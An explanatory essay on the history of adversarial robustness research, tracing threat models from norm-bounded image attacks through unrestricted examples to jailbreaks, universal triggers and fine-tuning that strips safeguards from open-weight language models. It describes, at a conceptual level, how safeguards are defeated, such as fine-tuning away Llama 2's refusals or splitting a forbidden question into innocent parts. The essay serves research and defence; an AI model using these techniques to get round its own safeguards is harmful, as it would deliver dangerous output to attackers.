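# New Threat Models as the Contribution of Safety-Motivated Robustness Research

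## Threat models and the claim about safety researchers

Adversarial robustness research studies how people can deliberately make a machine-learning model fail and how developers can stop them. According to one account of the field's recent history, researchers worried about severe or catastrophic risk from AI contributed few defence techniques, and their larger contribution was a set of new threat models: attackers who want any harmful output at all, attackers who can retrain the model, and attackers who have a copy of it. The rival account is that academic researchers would soon have adopted the same threat models without the safety-motivated researchers.

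Adversarial machine learning is older than the language models that now dominate it. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites early examples including an attack on spam filters from 2004 and attacks on image classifiers from 2013. Attackers in those years had goals that were easy to state, such as getting a spam message past a filter, and researchers could measure the damage by counting errors. Much of the dispute over who contributed what concerns the later years, when the usual target changed from classifiers to language models.

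### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, what the attacker can do to it, and what counts as success. A system that withstands one attacker may fail against another with slightly more access, so a robustness score means very little unless its author specifies the threat model.

The standard example is an image classifier, a model that takes a photograph and returns a label. A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most 8, which is 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. On most photographs a person will hardly notice. But a photograph 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 numbers, and the attacker chooses all the changes together. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, showed the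 effect of this kind of attack in a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A leading model correctly labelled a picture of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a nearly invisible change to the picture, the model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence.

In this example, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong label, either any wrong label or, in a stricter version, one the attacker picks. Researchers often assume the worst case, in which the attacker has the whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). The attacker cannot change the model and can only alter the pixels of an input image, each by at most 8/255. The attack succeeds if the model's answer goes from right to wrong, and the defender's score is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack.

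In symbols, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the change the attacker adds. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, here as the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the limit on that size, 8/255. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate, for every pixel at once, which direction of change raises the loss, and then take small steps in that direction while staying within the limit. These attacks are called norm-bounded because the norm of the change cannot exceed a fixed limit.

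The bound is meant to keep the correct label the same. If an attacker could replace the cat with a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. A small change is a stand-in for one that leaves a person still seeing a cat. Rando and colleagues say that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and critics had already argued in 2018 that few real attackers work under such a limit. Carlini said of his own example that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole. He thought it mattered anyway because it showed how easily someone can make a model behave badly in settings where errors do matter.

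The best-known defence takes the attacker's problem and puts it inside the training of the model:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The letter θ stands for the model's weights, and the average runs over the training images. The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model does well on the changed images. Researchers call this adversarial training. It takes a lot of compute because every training step includes a small attack, and it helps only up to a point. In *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, Aidan O'Gara (2023) noted that on CIFAR-10, a benchmark for sorting small pictures into ten categories, the most robust models still failed on 3 of every 10 inputs against a limited attack.

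The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε expresses the threat model in both formulas. Changing that condition changes the problem the defence solves, sometimes so much that the old method no longer works. For instance, nobody knows a good way to carry out the inner maximisation over every text a person could type into a chatbot.

### Language models and the attacker's access

A language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and in the process it picks up knowledge that could help someone do harm. Developers then train it further to refuse harmful requests, a step called safety training. That knowledge can stay in the model's weights after safety training, so an attacker can try to recover it.

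Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it to give a model a house style or a speciality. Safety training is usually fine-tuning too, so it is unsurprising that more fine-tuning can undo it.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets an attacker fine-tune a language model with far less memory than full fine-tuning takes. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each chosen table W unchanged and trains a correction, the product of two thin tables B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

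A developer can let outsiders fine-tune a model in two ways. It can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Or it can offer a fine-tuning interface, where it keeps the weights, trains the model on a customer's examples using its own machines, and lets the customer use the result. With an interface, the developer can screen the examples, monitor how customers use the altered model and close accounts. With open weights, it has none of these controls and cannot take the model back.

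Attacks on a model's weights would not have made sense under the old threat model. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker who could fine-tune an image classifier would win trivially, by training it to be inaccurate. Someone attacking a language model wants it to keep working at least well enough to supply the harmful information, so attacking the weights becomes a real problem with a measurable result. This somewhat favours the rival account, because part of the change in threat models came from the change in what people were attacking, regardless of who was doing the research.

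### Three kinds of contribution

*Position Paper: Beyond Robustness Against Single Attack Types* (2024) divides robustness research into designing attacks and designing defences, and treats threat models as something that attacks follow. Most people in the field would recognise this division, but it has no separate category for work that introduces new threat models. The claim about safety researchers needs a finer division into new techniques, new threat models, and new evidence that a threat model matters.

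Javier Rando made a similar distinction in an essay for ICLR Blogposts, *Do not write jailbreak papers* (2025). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Rando complained that a typical academic jailbreak paper takes a model already known to be vulnerable to some method and shows that a variant of the method has a 5% higher success rate. Rando would rather see papers that uncover unknown vulnerabilities or explore new threat models as new kinds of product appear.

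Work on tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal activations that defeat its safeguards, includes an example of each kind. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) contributed a technique, a training method called TAR meant to keep safeguards intact through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. There was already evidence that such an attacker mattered. The safeguards in Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, held up quite well against hostile prompts, but a few steps of fine-tuning removed them. The speaker in a FAR.AI talk with the same title as the paper recalled that somebody had done this within about a week of the model's release.

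*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) mainly contributes a broader threat model, arguing that the field had settled on too narrow a view of the attacker. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may never need to retrain it, because manipulating its instructions or internal representations takes far fewer resources. In experiments on three open-weight models, safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remained brittle under these attacks.

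It is easy to write "suppose the attacker has the weights", but a threat model is of little use to other researchers until it also specifies how much computing power the attacker has, how much of the model's usefulness must survive, and what output counts as harmful. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a framework for comparing attacks and safeguards, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models. They built it because earlier tampering papers had used different datasets, metrics and attack settings, which made their results hard to compare. Credit for a threat model could therefore go to the first person who mentioned the attacker or to the first who defined the attacker well enough to test against, and these may be different people.

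### Who counts as safety-motivated

The claim also requires a way to tell safety-motivated research from other research. The three available tests are the authors' stated aim, their institution, and their funder.

The first is the most natural, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a version of it in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched for papers on safe, robust or aligned AI and excluded, among others, those whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, which left 383. The test is generous, since the largest group of papers that passed concerned noise and outliers in data, which have little to do with catastrophe.

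The same test can also miss people. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) opens with medicine, roads and command centres, and a reader could take it for ordinary engineering. Dan Hendrycks, one of its authors, explained in the Alignment Newsletter that this was deliberate. The paper was written for mainstream machine-learning researchers, so it avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and left existential risk implicit or only hinted at it. Hendrycks considered adversarial robustness directly relevant to that risk.

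Classifying papers by institution avoids having to guess researchers' motives. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) did this, collecting 80 papers from AI companies and sorting them by topic. But institutions employ people with mixed motives, and many people with the relevant motive work elsewhere. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), a catalogue of research on the safety of "transformative" AI that Jess Riedel compiled with a colleague, illustrates the problem. A commenter named Jacob, evidently the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, noticed that it listed one robustness paper by Hendrycks but omitted another from the same year with four times the citations. The main difference was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel conceded that the method favoured safety organisations, because there was no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers.

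The funder test has the opposite weakness. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, gave AI safety grants in 2015. A commenter on the forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) observed that a number of the recipients were academics from outside effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the early funding for AI safety. A grant shows what the funder wanted, but the researcher may have wanted to publish a good paper on verification. A doctoral student at an ordinary university who has a stipend from a risk-focused funder, and whose paper's introduction discusses self-driving cars, is safety-motivated on one of the three tests.

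Some surveys ignore motive. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) scored 6,442 papers by whether they matched safety or ethics keywords. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research on keeping AI systems working as intended in the real world, and mentions malicious inputs as something they may encounter. These are reasonable ways to map a field, but they are useless for this question because defining safety research by content includes much academic robustness research and leaves nobody to compare the safety researchers with.

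### Who has made the claim, and who doubts it

The full claim combines arguments that several people made separately, and O'Gara came closest to stating it. In a post defending robustness as a topic for safety researchers, O'Gara wrote that some work by "safety-minded folks" seemed very valuable for drawing more people to the problem and "refocusing them on more useful subproblems". O'Gara complained that the attackers being studied were artificially narrow and listed neglected alternatives, including language models and attackers who can use any input. This covers the first of the three new threat models. O'Gara excluded open weights by assumption, reasoning that robustness to hostile inputs cannot stop someone from fine-tuning a downloaded model.

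Stephen Casper of MIT came closest to making this claim about attacks on model weights in his talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, which argued that resistance to tampering might be one of the biggest priorities for "safety-motivated" research on safeguards. The talk is good evidence that safety researchers adopted this threat model, but it only weakly suggests that they were the first to have it.

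Not everyone in the safety community took up robustness early, either. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the community had often assumed models would become robust on their own as they became more capable.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention researchers who question whether the "AI safety" community has made any unique contribution, and their own review presents AI safety as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. Only 49 of the papers they reviewed dealt with adversarial attacks, and their search ended in November 2023, too early to include much of the work on language models. Andrew Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), argued that robustness had never been especially neglected because companies need it to sell products. But Critch was writing about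 changing environments rather than attackers, and partly credited the growth of AI safety for the increase in robustness work in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* tried to estimate academia's overall contribution to the field. Its author guessed that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, discounted their relevant work by 80% relative to work aimed directly at the problem, and concluded that academia contributed on the same order as the dedicated safety groups. The author had low confidence in these figures. Buck Shlegeris replied that the dedicated groups did something like 70% of the work by value, because people who are trying to do something else rarely solve the core problems. Neither estimate is specific to threat models.

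The most useful exchange is between Riedel and Steinhardt in the comments on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, because it directly addresses the counterfactual. Riedel thought the Hendrycks papers would still have happened if nobody did research out of concern for transformative AI. Steinhardt disagreed, but granted that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, and said most of the DeepMind papers in the catalogue would also fail such a strict test. Steinhardt also credited two early papers, one of which Steinhardt co-wrote, with opening up neural network verification, a defence technique. If Steinhardt counts as safety-motivated, this counts against the half of the claim that says safety researchers added little to defences.

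A three-year delay may be a large concession to the rival account for image classifiers, but it would have done more harm with open-weight language models. Llama 2's safeguards lasted about a week, and developers who learned of that attacker three years late would by then have released several more generations of models that they could not recall.

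## The case against small-perturbation robustness

The idea of an attacker who is allowed to use any input predates chatbots. Machine-learning researchers argued about it in 2018, when attacks still usually targeted image classifiers. One of the leading critics of norm-bounded attacks had helped make them standard.

Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, coined the term "adversarial examples" and co-wrote the early paper that proposed counting a classifier's errors within a fixed distance of each test image. By June 2018 he was warning an audience of security researchers not to treat that measure as a model of real attacks. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) called the norm-bounded game a toy and compared it to the fruit flies used in genetics laboratories. He considered it good for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical security.

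Many papers justified the bound by suggesting that a real attacker would want to go unnoticed. Goodfellow justified it as a way to avoid labeling test images by hand. An attacker can send a classifier any image, so ideally a researcher would test it on any image. But the researcher has to know the correct label for each one, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original label still holds, so a computer can score the altered image. On this view, the limit ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, and Goodfellow called it a common misconception that the aim was to keep the change invisible.

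### Five kinds of attacker

A month later, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues (2018) examined papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and gave security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they asked what an attacker could submit to a real system and sorted the answers into five classes.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | A realistic attacker |
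|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Banned visitors in disguise, passing face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
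| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | A spammer, or an author of malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The first row is empty because "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling case of a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change. Subtlety often helps, but an attacker who can't achieve it will make a cruder change or start from a different image. For example, a pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the edges because customers will still watch it. Yet well over fifty defence papers give the attacker a randomly chosen test image and allow only changes within a norm bound, and these rules come closest to the empty row.

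When those papers mentioned a practical danger, it was most often a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs over. Other examples were no more convincing. Altering a number plate to confuse a traffic camera, for instance, would mostly just lead a person to check the photograph.

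The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost impossible to see, but for most pictures it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

Gilmer and colleagues added an argument based on an attack that needs no perturbation, which they called the test set attack. Every classifier gets some ordinary images wrong, so an attacker can keep sending ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many published defences raised the error rate on ordinary images, which made the defended model easier to beat this way than an undefended one.

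The paper records Goodfellow's disagreement with his co-authors on this point. He thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. Small-perturbation errors are predictable and shared by many models, so an attacker can rely on them, unlike random mistakes. How much ordinary accuracy to give up then depends on how often attacks occur. For one defence he had worked on, the trade was worthwhile only if the specified attack made up at least 7.1% of the model's inputs.

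The paper also includes a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The best defence known at the time, from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, had survived many attempts to break it within its norm bound. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, leaving the digit readable, the defended model got every image wrong. They also drew a straight line at a random angle across the digit, which fooled the model within six tries half the time and required no access to its weights. They called the background result unsurprising because the defence wasn't designed for such changes. But Goodfellow and his co-authors on the original paper had hoped that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to other problems, and this defence did not carry over to these changes.

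Computer security researchers already knew most of this. Gilmer and colleagues exempted older research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism because it had always dealt with realistic attackers. One of their examples is a "content troll" who wants to get any objectionable material onto a social media site and does not care how altered it looks. This troll closely resembles the attackers who later targeted language models.

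### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Two months later, a group that again included Goodfellow tried to build a test around the least restricted kind of attacker. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest between people who build classifiers and people who try to fool them. They chose an easy task, telling a bird from a bicycle, so that any failure would be hard to excuse.

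In the contest announced in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), a defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its code and weights and may submit any picture. The announcement suggests photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models. At least three people then review each picture. They must all be certain that it shows one of the two things and not the other, and the bird or bicycle must be complete, unobstructed and large in the frame. The defence is broken if the classifier confidently gives the opposite answer for even one picture that passes this review.

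In symbols, let o(x) be the label on which the human judges agree for image x. The defender needs

f(x) = o(x) or f(x) = abstain, for every x on which the judges agree

The new threat model drops the perturbation δ and its norm bound ε. People now decide the correct label, which was previously determined using the bound.

The defender's task looks more feasible because a classifier may abstain on every attack image without penalty. To stop defenders from submitting a model that always abstains, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. Half the prize money would go to the first defence that survived 90 days of attacks.

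Brown and colleagues also estimated how little of the space of possible images the norm-bounded game covers. An image 229 pixels on a side, with 256 possible values per pixel, can take 256^(229²) forms. A fairly generous bound of 16 leaves about 32 values per pixel, or 32^(229²) images around each test picture. With 40,152 test pictures the share covered is at most

40,152 × (32/256)^(229²)

The paper gives this as about 1 in 10^4,494, though the formula works out to about 1 in 10^47,354. Neither figure is very informative, because nearly all of those images are static that no judge would call a bird or a bicycle. A comparison with the images people can recognise would be more useful, but nobody knows how to count those.

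The organisers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks and openly acknowledged its weakness. To demonstrate it, they wrote a defence in a few lines of code that added random noise to each picture and rounded the model's confidence to 0 or 1. This hid the signals that the two pixel-changing attacks needed to find errors, but it made the classifier no better at recognising pictures. Such tricks should fail in the full contest, where attackers could study a defence and respond to it.

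The full contest seems never to have started. The project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists warm-up scores for an undefended network, which got 1.6% of the images from one attack right and 4% from another. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on everything. In April 2020 the organisers were checking that entry and preparing to launch, according to a status note preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The last change to the code came that September. A user later asked, "Has this contest been abandoned ?", in a question also listed on Ecosyste.ms. Two of the three attacks in the original warm-up were norm-bounded, and the third used rotations and shifts, so the only part of the contest that anyone finished mostly tested robustness to small perturbations, as earlier work had.

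### An academic attack from the same year

Four months before the contest, Song, Kushman and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft Research released the first draft of *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018). The paper explicitly presents attacks without a norm bound as a new threat model. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any legitimate image x for which f(x) ≠ o(x), where o(x) is again the label a person would give. Every image produced by a successful norm-bounded attack meets this definition, as do many other images.

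Their method uses a generative model, which turns random numbers into new images of whatever class the user requests. They searched for images that the target classifier misclassified, then asked five paid workers to label each one. An attack counted as successful when the workers' majority label matched the digit the researchers had requested and the classifier's label did not.

Song and colleagues tried their attack on two certified defences for MNIST. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer on certain images. For the stronger defence, by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, the proof guaranteed that norm-bounded attacks could succeed on no more than 5.8% of images. The new attack succeeded 88.8% of the time. For the other, by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, the limit was 35%, and the new attack succeeded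 86.6% of the time. Against Madry's defence, which used adversarial training and had no such proof, it succeeded 85.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the best published norm-bounded attack.

The two numbers in each pair measure different things. The guarantee covers a fixed set of images, while Song and colleagues searched for images that the classifier would get wrong and counted how many still looked right to people. The results show that errors are easy to find outside the bound, but they give little indication of how common the errors are. Song and colleagues noted that they had not broken the certified defences, whose proofs still held. People could also often detect the images. In the test against the Raghunathan defence, workers who saw one next to a real digit picked out the fake 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They picked out the fake 92.9% of the time when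 it came from an older attack whose limit had been raised until it succeeded about as often as the new one.

### Motives and affiliations

The contest is the best candidate for a safety-motivated contribution here, but its authors' backgrounds are mixed evidence of that motivation. Five of the six worked at Google Brain. The sixth, Paul Christiano of OpenAI, was already known for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Nicholas Carlini, one of the five at Google Brain, later told an alignment audience in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he was a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone else in the room.

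"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" called for classifiers that never make confident mistakes, both to stop attackers and to prevent accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to see a pedestrian or a home assistant texting a private message to the wrong person. It did not mention catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Readers who knew Christiano's other work could see the connection, since anyone worried about such risks would value a powerful system that never makes a confident mistake, but other readers would take it for a paper on reliable engineering.

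The funding evidence is also ambiguous. The contest's code ended up in the account of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy also reimbursed Steinhardt and three colleagues for $2,351 of technology costs in a study of robustness to "unforeseen adversaries", under its programme on risks from advanced AI. So the funder was interested in attackers who are not limited by the norm bound, though the reimbursement was very small.

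Song and colleagues look like ordinary academics by affiliation, and they wrote about security threats such as counterfeit traffic signs. But they thanked the Future of Life Institute for funding, alongside Intel and the US National Science Foundation. They also thanked Goodfellow for discussions, so the two groups had some contact. They first called their attacks "generative adversarial examples" and later changed this to "unrestricted", noting that the people running the contest were using the same word at the same time.

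This does not fit the claim about safety researchers very well. Goodfellow and Gilmer argued from security needs, and the Stanford group published the new threat model before the contest did. The contest added a precise way to decide who had won when the attacker could send anything. Christiano and Catherine Olsson, a Google Brain engineer, share credit for that method with mainstream researchers.

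### Why most researchers kept the bound

The critics persuaded few researchers. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had been some work on unrestricted attacks, but that the vast majority of research stayed with the norm-bounded problem. In the same year as the bird-or-bicycle contest, the field's largest conference accepted a rival competition, the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), which started from small, almost imperceptible perturbations.

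Convenience explains much of this, because the norm-bounded game fits in one equation, a computer can run the attack and score it, and two groups that use the same limit can compare results. Carlini said in his talk that he could tell within two days whether a defence of this kind worked. Researchers had written over nine thousand papers on the problem in ten years, by his count, but they still often got the evaluation wrong. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later tests had shown to be weaker than reported, and Carlini demonstrated that changing one character in the test code cut a recent defence's accuracy from 92% to 5%. Such mistakes in the easy game gave researchers reason to doubt results from a harder one.

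Unrestricted attacks also need human judges, who cost money and disagree with each other. For this reason, the contest's organisers planned to limit each team to ten attack images a day. They chose two categories that are easy to tell apart, but people still wrote in to ask what "occluded" meant, how a "picture" differed from a "depiction", and which of the supplied images counted as unambiguous. Hundreds of categories, many of them similar breeds of dog, would have led to far more disputes.

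The critics had no agreed replacement. Gilmer and colleagues suggested training models without some families of visible changes, then testing them on those changes. They also wanted a better automatic measure of whether two images show the same thing, but the best available measures relied on deep neural networks, which have the weakness the measure was supposed to detect. Against the least constrained attackers, they advised working on one concrete threat at a time. This is sensible advice for someone protecting a spam filter, but it doesn't give researchers a shared leaderboard for comparing their results.

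Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, separated two reasons to care about adversarial examples, which helps to explain how researchers could accept the criticism and carry on. One is that nobody knows how to build a classifier that resists them, and solving this research problem could teach us something about machine learning. The other is that somebody might actually use them to attack a system. Olsson thought that machine-learning experts usually understood the difference but that journalists and policy people often missed it. One reader replied that the papers often didn't state which reason motivated the work, and wondered whether researchers presented a research problem as a threat because they thought reviewers expected it.

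The best defence of the norm-bounded game as a research problem is that it was a necessary first step. An unrestricted attacker can also make any small change that fools a classifier, so a model that fails against small perturbations will also fail against unrestricted attacks. Goodfellow made a version of this argument in his paper with Gilmer, describing work on small perturbations as basic research that might later improve security.

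The logic is sound, except that a model that abstained on every altered image could win the bird-or-bicycle contest and still do badly on a benchmark that counts only correct answers. But it shows only what a finished system must be able to do, not what researchers should work on first. Working on the small problem first makes sense if progress there carries over, and the MNIST experiment suggested that it did not carry far. Carlini also showed that progress on the small problem had slowed, with the best scores on the CIFAR-10 benchmark climbing steadily until about 2020 and then levelling off. In *2021 attacks that matter*, Carlini (2021) had already told researchers that they had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should turn to real systems such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers.

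Rando and colleagues pointed out that researchers needed a bound on perturbation size only because a classifier's right answer depends on its input. A chatbot that should never give instructions for making a weapon should withhold them whatever the user types, so a researcher who extracts them does not need to know how far the prompt was from some original.

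## Attacks that seek any harmful output

Whether an attack on an image classifier has succeeded depends on what the picture shows. Someone who wants harmful text from a chatbot doesn't need a starting input. Let f(x) be the model's reply to an input x, and let J be a judge, either a person or a program, that reads a reply and returns "harmful" or "harmless". The attacker needs

J(f(x)) = harmful, for at least one x

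and the defender needs J(f(x)) = harmless for every x that anyone could type. The formula has no original input and no distance. The bird-or-bicycle contest had already dropped the norm bound, but its reviewers still had to look at each picture to decide the right answer. For the chatbot, the right answer is the same whatever the input. Rando and colleagues call this a shift from input-dependent to input-independent constraints.

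A language model's output f(x) is also less definite than a classifier's. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. If a prompt has probability p of getting a harmful reply, an attacker who sends it n times gets at least one harmful reply with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this is 22% after 25 tries and 63% after 100. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries.

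### Is the new problem harder or easier?

Rando and colleagues think it is harder, partly because researchers no longer have the bound as a common standard. Attacks on chatbots include role-play, very long conversations and strings of gibberish, and no natural limit covers all of them. Some inputs arguably shouldn't count as attacks. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, J returns "harmful" even though the user has learned nothing.

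Attacks are also harder to find for text than for images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, but can only swap one word for another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, and the gradient methods that work on images give only rough guidance on which to try. Human experts still find better attacks than automated methods do, which was not true of image classifiers.

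This removes a useful check on researchers' mistakes. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that an attacker with no limits could always beat an image classifier, so if a defence seemed to survive unlimited attacks, the test was faulty. But automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limits, so a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

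Rando and colleagues argue that harmful outputs are hard to rule out because the same knowledge can take many forms. An attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones, get a harmless reply to each, and combine the replies. A judge that reads one reply at a time would miss this. They are responding to the view that the problem has become easier, since an image classifier has to be right about every picture, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs and can refuse whenever it is in doubt.

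The goal seems simple to state, as the opposing view holds, but it can still be very hard to reach. A chatbot that refuses everything meets it perfectly. The difficulty comes from also having to stay useful, which again requires judging which requests are acceptable.

### Academic attacks on text generators

In September 2018, the month of the bird-or-bicycle contest, He and Glass (2018) at MIT stated the new goal almost exactly in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*. They asked whether any input would make a dialogue model produce an "egregious" reply, such as an insult or a threat. They noted that, unlike earlier attacks, their method sought outputs that were totally unacceptable rather than merely wrong, and did not require the input to be close to a real one, because a helpful assistant should not reply that way to any input.

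They trained small dialogue models on three collections of conversations, including technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They then wrote 1,000 malicious sentences and searched for an input that would trigger each one. When the models always picked the most likely next word, they found no triggers on the two polite collections. On the third, film subtitles, which contain plenty of abuse, they found triggers for 3% to 6.6% of the sentences.

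Many more sentences passed a looser test, which required only that some natural-sounding input make the model rate the malicious sentence at least as likely, per word, as it rated real replies. Between 19% and 61% of the list passed, depending on the model and the data. A sentence could pass and still be very unlikely to appear. For one of the Ubuntu models, the threshold was an average log-probability of −3.95 per token. A four-word threat with its end marker has five tokens, so one that only just passed would come up about once in 380 million replies to its trigger. Any particular ordinary reply is also rare, so the result does show that the models had no particular tendency to avoid abuse. He and Glass thought this was because training gave the models examples of what to say but none of what not to say. The support chats, for example, were full of advice about "killing" processes, which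 the model could turn into a threat against the user.

A stronger demonstration came a year later from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and two American universities. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings of tokens that would cause a chosen kind of error when placed next to any input. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 with one six-token string that was nonsense to a human reader, and 63 of the 100 samples they read contained an explicitly racist statement. The rate was 2% when the prompt was only the string's one word for a racial group. Anyone could use the string without access to the model's weights, although the researchers had needed the weights to find it. The string also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times as large, where 58% of samples were explicitly racist.

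Wallace and colleagues wrote about security and about understanding what models had learned, but not about catastrophic risk. Their acknowledgements list grants from the US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

GPT-2 could produce toxic text without any attacker. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) collected about 100,000 half-sentences from the web, gave them to five language models and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. Even when the half-sentence was not toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries was between 44% and 60%, and for GPT-2 it was 48%. If every prompt had been equally risky, that 48% would mean a toxic continuation in about 2.6% of individual tries.

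They also tried several remedies on GPT-2. Blocking a list of offensive words lowered the 48% only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. None was reliable, and 327 prompts got at least one highly toxic continuation from every model in the study, including the treated ones.

None of these models had safety training, so the attacks weren't yet harmful-output attacks in the full sense, where the model produces something it has learned to withhold. The main worry was that an innocent user would receive abuse, whereas in later work the user is usually the attacker and wants the model's help to harm someone else.

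### Facebook's hired attackers

Facebook came closer to the later threat model because it was concerned about people deliberately provoking chatbots. The standard cautionary example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into posting racist messages in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started by building a classifier that detects offensive messages from people. Using a method borrowed from a secure programming contest, they paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe, retrained it on those messages and sent the workers back to attack the new version. Workers scored one point for each offensive message that got past the classifier, up to five per session. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the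 third.

The messages also contained less profanity, which appeared in 18.2% of messages from people who were simply asked to write offensive ones but in only 1.2% of those from the third round of attacks. The attackers relied instead on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. Their average score rose back to 2.89 when they could reply to an existing conversation, because a message that is harmless on its own can be offensive as a reply, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

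The formula J(f(x)) does not fit this example. Instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whatever the prompt, but many replies are harmful only as answers to a particular prompt, so the judge must evaluate the prompt and reply together. The success condition becomes J(x, f(x)) = harmful. The attacker can still send any input, but success again depends on the input as well as the output, at least for the kinds of harm that early researchers studied most.

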